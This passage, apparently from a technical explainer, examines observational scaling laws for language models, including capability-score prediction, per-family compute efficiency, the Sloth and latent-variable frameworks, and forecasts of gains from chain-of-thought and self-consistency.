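However, a good sigmoid fit alone does not establish this, because a sigmoid with a steep enough slope is practically a jump. For three-digit addition, an additional task, going from 10% to 90% takes a sixfold increase in compute according to the fit with the lower cutoff, but only about 60% more compute according to the fit with the default cutoff. So even with the same task and method, the estimate of how abruptly the ability appears depends on which models are in the training set.

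Predictions from capability scores were noticeably worse for one task, IPA transliteration, which involves converting text to or from the phonetic alphabet. The mean squared error was 0.096, a typical miss of 31 points. Predictions from compute were much worse (0.42), but those from parameter count were slightly better (0.092), although the paper states that capability scores consistently predicted best. Ruan and colleagues suggested that their benchmarks might not cover the skills the task needs. They still considered the forecast of its emergence reasonable, but that description fits at most the broad shape of the curve.

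### How much depends on three components and the cutoff

Ruan and colleagues chose three components because three explained about 97% of the variance and gave the best predictions in most experiments. Adding a fourth improved the fit to the training models on all four main tasks but worsened the predictions for the test models. On word unscrambling, the training error more than halved while the test error rose almost sixfold, because the extra weight overfit to peculiarities of the weaker models used for training.

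Using too few components can increase the error more. With only PC-1 and PC-2, the error on subtraction was 0.36, about five times the error from compute alone. The choice of three components therefore matters a great deal, and the researchers made it after seeing the test results, so the errors in the table are somewhat optimistic. Models released after that choice provide a fairer test.

They also varied the cutoff so that the test set shrank from 60% of the models to 5%, and added up the error over the whole range. They did this once with a cutoff on compute and once with a cutoff on the target score. The second version is stricter because a model trained with little compute can still score well. Phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and Llama-2 7B scores 44%, though Phi-2 used about a quarter of the compute.

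Predictions from three capability scores had a lower total error than predictions from compute or parameter counts in seven of the eight comparisons, though in one of the seven, word unscrambling with the stricter cutoff, the difference from compute was negligible (0.0116 against 0.0118). The exception was Persian QA with a cutoff on compute, where the total error was 0.042 with three capability scores, 0.019 with compute and 0.006 with PC-1 alone. When hardly any of the training models beat chance, there may be too little data to fit even three weights.

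With the default cutoff, capability scores predicted arithmetic performance better than compute did on multiplication and two addition tasks, but worse on three-digit subtraction, where their mean squared error was 0.031, compared with 0.0028 for compute. Ruan and colleagues report more generally that capability scores still outperformed compute on arithmetic.

### Why one curve should fit every family

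The premise that a model's family makes no difference once its capability scores are known can be written

E[Y | S, family] = E[Y | S]

where E[ ] now stands for an expected value. No theorem guarantees this. It is plausible because most families share a similar architecture and learn from overlapping collections of web text, so the same skills tend to develop together. If one family had learned the target skill from special data that didn't affect the predictor benchmarks, all its models would lie above the curve.

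A low average error is only weak evidence against such deviations. With 30 test models, the mean squared error could be 0.0026 even if one family of four models missed by 14 points each and all the others fitted perfectly. It is better to check the misses family by family. If a family's models all fall on the same side of the curve, its recipe affects their performance on the task in a way that the capability scores don't capture.

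The S-shape is an assumption too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the best case for any law of this kind as a straight line between two transformed quantities:

f(y) = a · g(x) + b

Here y is the task score, x is the loss on held-out text, and f and g are functions that always rise or always fall. The observational method has the same structure, but it uses capability scores instead of loss, and f is the logit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* warns that this structure may not exist. On some tasks, scores fall as models improve (inverse scaling), or fall and then recover (U-shaped scaling). On others, an ability emerges without earlier signs.

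A sigmoid can represent scores that fall steadily as capabilities increase, by using negative weights, but it cannot represent scores that fall and then rise. On TruthfulQA, for example, scores fall with size among the Pythia models, yet the much more capable Qwen1.5-72B scores 60%. A sigmoid fitted only to the Pythia models' PC-1 and TruthfulQA scores would predict a very low score for the Qwen model. Adding more principal components might help, but only if the training set included models from the range where scores rise.

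Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty. Schaeffer and his co-workers found that scores correlated strongly with compute when measured as log probabilities, but that the correlation weakened with each step towards accuracy. This happened on every multiple-choice benchmark they tried, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Schaeffer attributes it to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 gets the question right if every wrong option has 0.10, but wrong if one of them has 0.31. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how probability shifts among particular wrong answers.

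The observational method avoids part of this problem because its predictors are mostly accuracies on similar tests. A model that tends to fall for tempting wrong options will probably score lower on both MMLU and the target test. But if the target test's wrong options are tempting in a way specific to that test, the capability scores won't reflect their effect.

### Skills that the predictors miss and tasks they duplicate

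The weights for three-digit subtraction show that a fit can succeed for doubtful reasons. XWinograd, which tests pronoun understanding in several languages, has a weight of 34.27 and HumanEval has 20.39, while Winogrande, another pronoun test, has −7.96. With these weights, scoring five percentage points higher on XWinograd raises the predicted subtraction accuracy from 50% to 85%, though there is no obvious reason why understanding pronouns would help a model subtract.

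Individual weights are hard to interpret when the predictors are correlated. Correlation is enough for prediction, but correlations among weak models may not hold among strong ones. The researchers recalculated the components without GSM8K on the smaller training set. In this version, PC-3 depends heavily on XWinograd, whereas in the full table it mainly reflected programming. The resulting curve predicted the stronger models fairly well, but it would probably have failed for a model trained mostly on English and arithmetic, which would subtract well but score poorly on XWinograd.

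The opposite problem is a predictor that nearly duplicates the target, which makes the prediction accurate but adds little to what was already known. Ruan and colleagues therefore removed GSM8K from the predictors for the arithmetic tasks, and left MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, out of a later set of targets. Duplication also hides contamination. If a model has seen the questions of both tests during training, both scores rise and the model still fits the curve.

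Baselines that use compute or parameter counts do not reveal such duplication, because a benchmark that nearly copies the target will easily predict it better than they do. A stricter baseline is the single predictor benchmark most similar to the target. If three capability scores predict the target no better than that benchmark does, the researcher can drop the PCA.

### Information lost in averages

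Schellaert and colleagues argued in 2024 that aggregate scores lose information needed for prediction. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. For example, on a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, one model might answer all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, while another answers 30 easy and 20 hard. Both score 50%. On a target task made up of similar hard questions, the first would score 0% and the second 40%, but a predictor that receives only the averages must predict the same score for both.

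Averaging over questions can also produce a curve that isn't a sigmoid. Suppose a model's chance of answering each question correctly follows a sigmoid in its capability, reaching 50% at a capability of −3 for the easy half of the questions and +3 for the hard half. The average score then rises, slows near 50% once models get nearly all the easy questions right, and rises faster again. The average is 13% at a capability of −4 and 37% at −2. A sigmoid fitted to those two points would predict 81% at a capability of 1, where the true average is 55%.

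Using several benchmarks recovers some of the lost information, since a model that is strong only on easy questions will do badly on the harder benchmarks. A researcher could also split MMLU into its subjects, or group questions by difficulty. However, every additional dimension adds another weight to fit, and a fourth component was already too many for the training sets in the BIG-Bench experiment. Averages are also less noisy than single questions, because much of the noise cancels out.

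Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, is a compromise. It estimates a difficulty for each question and a small number of abilities for each test-taker, so it can use individual answers without needing a separate ability for every question. Ruan and colleagues note that it resembles their own method. However, item response theory requires every model's answer to every question, whereas the observational method can work from a published table of averages.

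## How efficiently each model family turns compute into capability

Predicting a model's score from its benchmark results doesn't require knowing its training compute. But a developer planning a larger training run needs to know how much the extra compute would improve the model. The observational method predicts this using its third premise, that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability scores.

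The differences between families can be large. Qwen1.5-4B took about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP to train and scores 56.5% on MMLU. Llama-2 7B took 46% more, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, but scores 43.8%, so no single curve where MMLU scores rise with compute can fit both models.

### A straight line for each family

For a model m in family f, Ruan and colleagues assume

S(m) ≈ θ(f) · log C(m) + ν(f)

The slope θ(f) and the intercept ν(f) each contain one number per capability score, so a family with three components has three slopes and three intercepts. If the logarithm is to base 10, the slope is the gain in capability from ten times as much compute. The intercept is the capability the line gives at one unit of compute, which is 10²¹ FLOP in Ruan and colleagues' published formulas.

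If two families have equal slopes but different intercepts, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute to reach a given level of capability. If the slopes differ, the gap changes with scale and the lines eventually cross, so the family that does better among small models may do worse among large ones.

The formula for two-digit multiplication from the previous section provides examples of both. Substituting a family's line for S in the weighted sum P = βᵀS + α gives

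P = w(f) · log C + b(f), with w(f) = βᵀθ(f) and b(f) = βᵀν(f) + α

For Llama-2, the published values are w = 2.22 and b = −4.45. Applying the formula to the benchmark scores of the seven Qwen1.5 models and fitting a line to the results gives w = 2.37 and b = −4.05, so their line is nearly parallel to Llama-2's but higher. For OPT, P rises only from −3.83 to −2.18 as compute increases about 500-fold, a slope of roughly 0.6. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the predicted odds of a right answer by about 9 for Llama-2 and 11 for Qwen1.5, but by less than 2 for OPT.

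OPT's shallow slope may be partly due to the benchmarks. Its MMLU scores stay between 25% and 27%, about the level of guessing, and its HumanEval scores never exceed about 1%. Neither benchmark can register much improvement in that range, so a slope measured on weak models may be too low for stronger ones. Capability scores also have an upper limit, because they are weighted sums of percentages that cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line is at best an approximation for the middle of the range.

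Within that range, the line fits well. Ruan and colleagues report an R² above 0.9 for PC-1 within each family that had a consistent recipe and comparable compute estimates. R² is the share of variation the line accounts for. The relation also held for multilingual models such as BLOOM and code models such as StarCoder. PC-2 and PC-3 generally followed straight lines too, but with weaker correlations.

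An R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence of a linear relation when a family has few models. A line passes exactly through any two points, and three points of random noise produce an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Llama-2, which has three models. Qwen1.5 provides a better test because it has seven. Its line for P has an R² of 0.99, but the three middle models lie above the line and the other four below, which suggests slight curvature.

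### Equivalent compute

Because compute buys different amounts of capability in different families, Ruan and colleagues express capability in the compute of a single reference family, usually Llama-2. A model's equivalent compute, C̄, is the training compute that the reference family would need to match it. Setting the model's P equal to the reference family's line and solving for compute gives

log C̄ = (P − b(ref)) / w(ref)

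Suppose the reference family follows P = 2 log₁₀ C − 46, with C in FLOP. A model with P = 1 has log₁₀ C̄ = (1 + 46) / 2 = 23.5, so its equivalent compute C̄ is 10^23.5, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the model used 10²³ FLOP, it is about 3.2 times as efficient as the reference family.

The next table shows the calculation for five real models, using the published formulas for two arithmetic tasks and Llama-2 as the reference. All values are in units of 10²² FLOP.

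| Model | Actual compute | Equivalent compute, two-digit multiplication | Equivalent compute, three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.2 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 9.3 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Qwen1.5-4B appears about 2.4 times as efficient as Llama-2 on both tasks. Llama-2 7B's equivalent compute differs slightly from its actual compute because the reference line does not pass exactly through that model's data point.

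Equivalent compute depends on the task because each task has its own weights β, so a comparison of two families' efficiency is incomplete without the task or capability it refers to. For example, StarCoderBase is about half as efficient as Llama-2 for multiplication but equally efficient for subtraction.

It may also need a scale. If a model's family has slope w and intercept b, dividing its equivalent compute by its actual compute gives

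C̄ / C = 10^((b − b(ref)) / w(ref)) · C^(w / w(ref) − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the second factor is 1 and the ratio is the same at every size. The ratio is nearly the same across sizes for Qwen1.5, which, according to its fitted line, is about 2.1 times as efficient as Llama-2 at 10²³ FLOP and 2.4 times at 10²⁴.

The ratio for OPT varies far more. OPT-66B's equivalent compute is about 15% of the compute it used. The same calculation for multiplication makes OPT-125M 14 times as efficient as Llama-2, which is hardly credible. The smallest Llama-2 model used about 600 times as much compute as OPT-125M, so the calculation extends a line through three large models to a level of compute far below any of theirs. Equivalent compute is most trustworthy between 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the range that the Llama-2 models cover.

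### Correcting compute for the ratio of data to parameters

Part of the difference between families comes from how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Owen's correction for overtraining, described in the first section, removes this part. It starts from a law for the loss such as the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however many parameters (N) and training tokens (D) the model has. The other letters are fitted constants, unrelated to the α and β used above. For a given compute budget, 6ND, one combination of N and D gives the lowest loss, and using fewer parameters with more data, or more parameters with less data, gives a higher loss. Scaled compute is the smallest budget that reaches the actual model's loss.

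A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, and let k be a model's actual ratio divided by 20. The formula then gives

scaled compute = C · [(k^0.15 + k^−0.15) / 2]^−6.67

Llama-2 70B was trained on 29 tokens per parameter, and its scaled compute is 99% of its raw compute. For Llama-2 7B, trained on 286 tokens per parameter, the figure is 60%, or 5.0 × 10²² FLOP out of 8.4 × 10²². The 70B model therefore has 10 times the raw compute of the 7B model but nearly 17 times the scaled compute. This wider gap lowers Llama-2's slope on the multiplication task from 2.22 against raw compute to about 1.8 against scaled compute. So some of the slope against raw compute arises because the smaller models use compute less efficiently.

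Correcting compute for the imbalance between parameters and data does not always bring families closer together. Gemma 2B and OPT-66B used almost equal compute, but Gemma was trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter and OPT on fewer than 3. The simplified version of the correction reduces Gemma's compute to 18% of its original value and OPT's to 75%. Gemma then has about a quarter of OPT's compute, yet it scores 15 points higher on MMLU. The imbalance cannot explain Gemma's advantage, and correcting for it makes the remaining difference in efficiency larger. Each family's intercept and slope still include the effects of data quality and content.

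### One set of slopes for every family

Estimating a separate slope for each family requires several models per family, but the observational method was meant to overcome a shortage of models within families. *Sloth* ("skills scaling laws"; Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) assumes that families share the same slopes and differ only in their intercepts, so a single small model can be enough to estimate a new family's intercept.

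Sloth describes each model by a few latent skills, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from the scores. For skill k of a model in family f, the formula is

z(k) = a(f,k) + b₁(k) · log N + b₂(k) · log D + b₃(k) · log N · log D

The intercept a(f,k) measures the family's efficiency at producing the skill. It includes the effects of everything about training that the rest of the formula leaves out, such as data quality and post-training. All families share the three b coefficients. If b₁ equals b₂ and b₃ is 0, N and D affect the result only through their product, and so only through compute. The formula then reduces to Ruan and colleagues' line with the same slope for every family.

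Two models with equal compute can have different skills even within one family. The product term, which combines parameter count and training data, lets the benefit of extra parameters depend on the amount of data. Maia Polo and colleagues added it after noticing that scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard barely rose with size in the Pythia family, which was trained on little data, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on much more.

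A second equation converts the skills into a score on benchmark j:

score(j) = c(j) + (1 − c(j)) · σ(λ(j)ᵀz + d(j))

Here c(j) is the score from guessing, λ(j) contains the benchmark's weight on each skill, and d(j) reflects how easy the benchmark is. The more flexible version replaces the sigmoid with a small neural network whose output can only rise as its input rises. Because the skills are inside the S-shaped function, they can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%. This avoids the upper limit on a weighted sum of percentages.

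Sloth takes seconds to fit on a laptop. For 12 benchmarks, three skills and 30 families, it has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a model that gives every family a separate intercept on every benchmark.

Maia Polo and colleagues extended Ruan and colleagues' collection to 30 families, or 53 if base and instruction-tuned versions count separately. The 12 benchmarks came from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each test family, they trained on the other families plus the test family's smallest model, then predicted its larger ones. To avoid making this too easy, they removed, for instance, a base family's instruction-tuned counterpart from the training data when testing that base family.

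The baselines included a sigmoid function of compute with one intercept for all families, as in Owen's study, and another with a separate intercept for each family. A third baseline predicted principal components from compute and converted them back into benchmark scores. The last, "Size and Tokens", used the same inputs as Sloth but fitted a separate curve to each benchmark instead of using skills shared across benchmarks.

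Across families, Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of Size and Tokens, and it often beat the baselines. The results for the Yi-1.5 family, whose models have 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, show where the gains come from. The table gives the average error in percentage points over the six benchmarks of the first leaderboard.

| Method | Error for Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|
| Compute, one intercept for all families | 11.0 |
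| Compute, one intercept per family | 2.3 |
| Three principal components predicted from compute | 3.9 |
| Size and Tokens | 1.8 |
| Sloth, three skills, ordinary sigmoid | 3.0 |
| Sloth, three skills, flexible curve | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the family its own intercept, which cuts the error of the compute curve by almost four fifths. Sloth adds much less, and with an ordinary sigmoid it does worse than that simple curve. Yi-1.5 is only one family, but the result suggests that knowing how well one small model performs matters more than which of the better formulas is used.

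A second experiment included the two smallest models of each test family in the fit, which was enough to estimate a separate slope for each family. For Yi-1.5, the compute curve with its own slope and intercept had an error of 6.5 points, up from 2.3 with a shared slope and only one Yi-1.5 model in the fit. The second task was somewhat harder because only the largest model was left to predict, but the error of Size and Tokens stayed at 1.8.

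The extra freedom probably hurt because the two smaller models are so close in size. If all three models were trained on the same amount of data, the gap in compute between the 9 and 34 billion parameter models is more than three times the gap between the 6 and 9 billion parameter models on a logarithmic scale. An error of 1 point in the difference between the two smaller models therefore grows to more than 3 points at 34 billion. A shared slope may predict better than one estimated from two models of similar size, even if it is slightly wrong for every family.

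Sloth can also forecast scores on tasks outside the leaderboards. A researcher fits the skill equations to the leaderboard scores, then uses existing models to fit a curve relating skills to scores on the new task. A planned model's size, training data and family give its predicted skills, and the curve converts these into a score. Maia Polo and colleagues did this for Llama-3 70B on HumanEval, without using that model's scores, and describe the accuracy as decent.

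The method usually needs at least one model from the family, so it cannot predict how efficient a wholly new training recipe will be. The flexible curve is also not guaranteed to hold for models very different from those in the training set.

### Prediction intervals

A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run needs to know how wrong a forecast could be. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with Sloth's, extends Sloth to give a range of likely scores. It uses the same equation for the skills, including the shared slopes.

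The main change is that Cai and colleagues treat a family's intercepts as a random draw from a normal distribution that all families share, with an average of zero, whereas Sloth estimates each intercept as a fixed number. Results from a family's tested models then narrow down where in that distribution the family lies. The estimates for a family with one tested model stay closer to the average than those for a family with five equally impressive ones, because a single good result could be luck.

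They also allow for noise in the benchmark scores. Instead of one predicted score, the framework gives a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If the mean is μ, the variance is

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where φ is larger for benchmarks with less noise. In an invented example with μ = 0.6 and φ = 99, the variance is 0.0024 and the standard deviation about 5 percentage points. Even with perfect knowledge of the family, a 95% interval would then extend roughly 10 points either side of the prediction.

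To construct an interval for a new model, the researcher repeats three random draws many times:

1. Draw the shared parameters, such as slopes and benchmark weights, from their estimated distribution.
2. Draw the family's intercepts from the distribution that remains after taking its tested models into account.
3. Use these values and the new model's size and data to draw a score from the beta distribution.

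The interval excludes equal shares of the lowest and highest simulated scores. It combines uncertainty about the general scaling law, the model family and the benchmark.

The data covered 285 models from 170 families on the same 12 benchmarks that Sloth used. There were so many families because fine-tuned versions counted as separate ones. The average family had 1.7 models, so most had too few to estimate their own slope. Cai and colleagues also prove that the estimates of the shared parameters approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family stays small. The proof assumes that the statistical model's form is correct, so it does not show that real families share a slope.

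Four skills were chosen using a standard measure that weighs fit against complexity, and each was tied to one benchmark: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning. The family intercepts for reasoning correlated above 0.5 with those for mathematics and common sense. Families that are efficient at one of these three skills thus tend to be efficient at the others, but not reliably enough for a single efficiency number to replace all four.

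The intervals may be too narrow because the framework assumes that, given a family's intercepts and a model's size and data, the remaining errors are independent across benchmarks. But a training run that goes unusually well is likely to raise several of a model's scores together, and the framework has no term for this because it attributes every shared deviation to the whole family.

### Are the models in a family alike?

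Developers often change the training recipe between model sizes in the same family. The Qwen1.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters had 2.4 trillion training tokens each, those with 7 to 32 billion had 4 trillion, and the 72B model had 3 trillion. In the first Llama family, the two smaller models had 1 trillion tokens each and the two larger ones had 1.4 trillion. Sloth's separate terms for parameters and data can account for these differences in the amount of data, but not for differences in its content.

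For Qwen1.5, the consequences seem modest. Under the multiplication formula, no model is more than about 0.28 in P off the family's line. That corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute, which is small compared with the factor of two between Qwen1.5 and Llama-2. A family whose recipe changes more, such as Phi with its synthetic data, could deviate further from a common line.

### Why the lower components may not follow compute across families

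Even if PC-2 and PC-3 rise with compute inside each family, as Ruan and colleagues found, they may show little relation to compute in a sample that mixes families. Suppose every family follows a perfect line with the same slope θ, and its intercept is unrelated to its compute. Across all models together, compute explains

R² = θ²V / (θ²V + U)

where V is the variance of log compute and U the variance of the intercepts. Take V = 1 and U = 0.01 as invented values. A component with a slope of 0.3 then has an R² of 90%, and one with a slope of 0.05 has an R² of only 20%, although both follow compute exactly within every family.

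The real models show a similar contrast. Subtracting a model's HellaSwag score from its HumanEval score gives a crude measure of how specialised it is in programming. This measure rises by only 7 percentage points from Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 70B, which used ten times as much compute. It differs by 62 points between OPT-66B and StarCoderBase, which used similar compute. Training data can therefore matter far more than compute for this kind of capability.

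Post-training adds further variation. Ruan and colleagues tested the relation on base models, one family at a time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses thousands of post-trained models and assigns each the compute of its base model, so many have identical compute but different scores. The effect of post-training also depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, base models come close to the best post-trained models with similar compute, but on MATH and IFEval they fall well short.

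Maia Polo and colleagues found a similar pattern. The skill they call knowledge, which mainly reflects scores on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, responded most to model size and training data. Their other two skills, reasoning and instruction following, seemed to depend more on the model family. Instruction tuning changed instruction following much more than size or data did.

In a mixed sample of post-trained models, PC-1 should therefore rise clearly with compute, while PC-2 and PC-3 should rise only faintly or not at all. This result would not contradict the trends within families of base models, because the differences between the samples could be enough to produce it. A direct test would apply the same post-training to every model size in several families and fit a separate line for each family. If PC-2 and PC-3 still did not rise with compute, their trends in base models would not carry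 over to the post-trained models that people use.

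## Predicting the gains from step-by-step reasoning and majority voting

A language model's score on a mathematics test depends partly on how researchers prompt it and how many answers they sample. Ruan and colleagues used the observational method to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency sampling would help stronger models. Neither technique changes the model, so anyone can measure their effects on public models.

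### Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

A language model might be asked, "A shop sells pens in packs of six for £4 a pack. Maya buys 30 pens and pays with a £50 note. How much change does she get?" In plain prompting, the model is given a few example questions with their answers, and it answers the new question immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also show the working, and the model writes out its own: 30 pens make five packs, five packs cost £20, and £50 minus £20 leaves £30.

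Self-consistency samples several reasoned solutions and takes the most common final answer. If five attempts end in £30, £20, £30, £46 and £30, the vote gives £30, the correct answer. The £20 answer is only the price of the pens, and the £46 answer comes from counting only one pack.

Voting doesn't help on every question. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, voting lowers it to 32%. When the wrong answers vary, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Voting therefore helps most on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one but not its only one.

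### Reading a gain from two curves

To predict the gain from a technique, Ruan and colleagues fit one curve to the models' scores with plain prompting and another to their scores with the technique. The predicted gain is the gap between the two curves. For GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, the published curves are

logit(plain) = 1.09x − 4.77

logit(chain-of-thought) = 2.04x − 5.53

where x is the base-10 logarithm of Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The next table shows the scores these curves give.

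| Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2% | 3% | 0.5 |
| 10²³ | 7% | 19% | 12 |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% | 46 |
| 10²⁵ | 40% | 93% | 53 |
| 10²⁶ | 66% | 99% | 33 |
| 10²⁷ | 85% | 99.9% | 14 |

The gain is small at first because both scores are near zero. It then grows because chain-of-thought scores rise earlier and more steeply than plain scores, and it peaks at about 56 points near 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After that it shrinks because chain-of-thought scores are almost at their maximum while plain scores are still improving.

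In logits, the gap is 0.95x − 0.76, which keeps growing with x. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.6 times as much with chain-of-thought as with plain prompting. So whether chain-of-thought becomes more or less useful with scale depends on whether one measures the gain in odds or in percentage points. The percentage-point gap peaks near the upper end of the range covered by the 2024 models, so its predicted decline is mostly extrapolation.

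The table applies directly only to Llama-2 models. Equivalent compute depends on the task and the prompting method, so a model from another family can have different values on the plain and chain-of-thought curves. For such a model, a researcher should calculate both predictions from its benchmark scores. The next table shows both predictions, calculated with the published formulas, for six base models trained with similar amounts of compute.

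| Model | Predicted plain score | Predicted chain-of-thought score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 3% | 6% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2B | 6% | 16% |
| Llama-2 7B | 6% | 16% |
| Llama 13B | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8% | 37% |

Llama 13B and Qwen1.5-4B have almost the same predicted score with plain prompting, but the predicted gain for the Qwen model is about twice as large. The plain score alone is therefore not enough to predict the gain.

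### The GSM8K experiment

Ruan and colleagues tested all their base models, including those trained on code. The chain-of-thought prompt contained eight worked examples. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, for both this prompt and the plain one. For self-consistency, they sampled five solutions at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness, and compared the majority answer with a single solution sampled in the same way.

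They removed GSM8K from the predictor benchmarks, because a model's published GSM8K score would have made the prediction trivial. The training set used the standard cutoff at Llama-2 7B's compute. The table shows the root mean squared error on the held-out models, in percentage points, for GSM8K and for BIG-Bench Hard, the other benchmark they tried.

| Target | From parameters | From compute | From three capability scores |
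|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 44 | 19 | 7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 47 | 19 | 7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, plain | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought | 33 | 6 | 10 |

On GSM8K, capability scores predicted performance much better than compute or parameter counts did. This advantage held across cutoffs. When the researchers varied the share of models held out from 60% to 5%, the total error from compute was about seven times that from capability scores for chain-of-thought, and five times for self-consistency. The number of components mattered more than the cutoff. Adding a fourth component raised the typical error for chain-of-thought from 7 points to 17, nearly as large as the error from compute.

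The training models that Ruan and colleagues describe as weak are weak only in compute. Phi-2 falls below the cutoff, yet the fitted chain-of-thought curve gives it about 69%, compared with about 60% for Llama-2 70B, a test model. Part of the test was therefore closer to interpolating between known scores than to forecasting from failing models to successful ones. A stricter test would hold out models by their GSM8K score, as the researchers did for the "emergent" tasks. For models released after May 2024, the preregistered curves gave reasonable forecasts, though the plain-prompting curve was somewhat off.

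Chain-of-thought steepens the scaling curve much more than self-consistency does. Switching from plain prompting to chain-of-thought nearly doubles the slope, from 1.09 to 2.04, while switching from one sampled solution to a majority vote among five raises it only from 1.97 to 2.19. For a Llama-2 model, the predicted gain from voting is about 4 points at 10²³ FLOP, 11 at 10²⁴ and 4 at 10²⁵.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because a single random sample is a weak baseline. At Llama-2 70B's level of compute, the curves give 55% for one random sample, 61% for greedy decoding and 66% for the vote. About half the gain from voting therefore only recovers what is lost by sampling randomly instead of decoding greedily. Generating five solutions also takes roughly five times as much compute as generating one.

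A gain of 5 points over greedy decoding is smaller than the typical error of either curve. The two errors may partly cancel, since a model that does unexpectedly well with one method will probably do so with the other. But the accuracy of the separate curves does not show how accurately they predict the difference. For a small gain, it would be better to measure the difference on each model and fit a curve to that.

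### BIG-Bench Hard

For BIG-Bench Hard, Ruan and colleagues rescaled each task's accuracy so that guessing would score zero, then averaged over the tasks. Chain-of-thought again improved the scaling trend, but less than on GSM8K. The slope rose from 1.26 to 1.62, and the predicted gain for Llama-2 70B was about 19 points, compared with 44 on GSM8K.

Compute predicted this average reasonably well, and with chain-of-thought its error was smaller than that of the capability scores (6 points against 10). The comparison is inexact because the capability-score fits also include Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose training compute is unknown. The compute curve also fitted the Phi models poorly. Still, the result suggests that compute, the simpler predictor, is worth trying first when the target is an average over many tasks.

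### What the weights can show

The fitted benchmark weights suggest what kind of model benefits most from a technique. In Ruan and colleagues' fits for GSM8K, the weight on MMLU rises from 2.13 with plain prompting to 2.90 with chain-of-thought, and the weight on HumanEval from 2.34 to 3.68. The weight on HellaSwag falls from 1.15 to 0.74. They concluded that improving general knowledge and programming increases the gain from chain-of-thought, while improving common sense does not necessarily do so.

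Some of this shift reflects the steeper curve, which makes the weights larger overall. As a share of all the weights, MMLU rises only from 23% to 26%, while HumanEval rises from 26% to 33%, so the emphasis shifts mainly towards programming.

The full formulas in the same paper's appendix suggest the reverse. MMLU's weight more than triples, from 1.53 to 5.03, while HumanEval's rises only from 1.92 to 2.58. The weight of XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, falls from 0.13 to −2.39. On BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU's weight falls from 1.41 to 0.84 with chain-of-thought, and HumanEval's rises from 3.63 to 5.62. The increase for HumanEval is the only part of the pattern that appears in all three sets of weights.

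Even that increase does not show that training on code improves step-by-step reasoning, because models with high HumanEval scores may also have been trained on more mathematics, or on cleaner data in general. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train models that differ only in the amount of code in their training data and measure the gain from chain-of-thought in each.

Ruan and colleagues also replotted the curves against each family's own compute. Most families benefited similarly, but the Phi and DeepSeek-Coder models began to benefit at lower levels of compute, and their gains then grew less steeply. This supports the view that training data affect the gain, but it does not identify which data are responsible.

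### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have released models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length before answering. During training, the model attempts many problems and receives a reward for good solutions, which makes the reasoning that led to them more likely in future. Ruan and colleagues did not study such models, and they listed using more computation when answering as future work.

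The paper's procedure does not transfer directly to RL training, because it compares the same model with and without a fixed technique. Every model gets the same eight worked examples, but the problems, rewards and duration of RL training vary between developers. RL training also changes the model, so the model's scores on the predictor benchmarks change too. A comparable study would need models from many developers, each tested before and after RL with the same limits on reasoning length.

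There appears to be no published study of this kind as of October 2026. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few works study RL scaling laws. Those that exist mostly follow the training process itself, so they address a different question.

Tan, Geng and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. They fitted a power law relating performance to the resources used in RL. Larger models learned more efficiently, and coefficients fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted the 72B model's learning efficiency. However, efficiency rose less as models grew and seemed to approach a limit. This is good evidence that RL gains can be predictable within a model family, but results from one family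 don't establish whether another developer's models would follow the same law.

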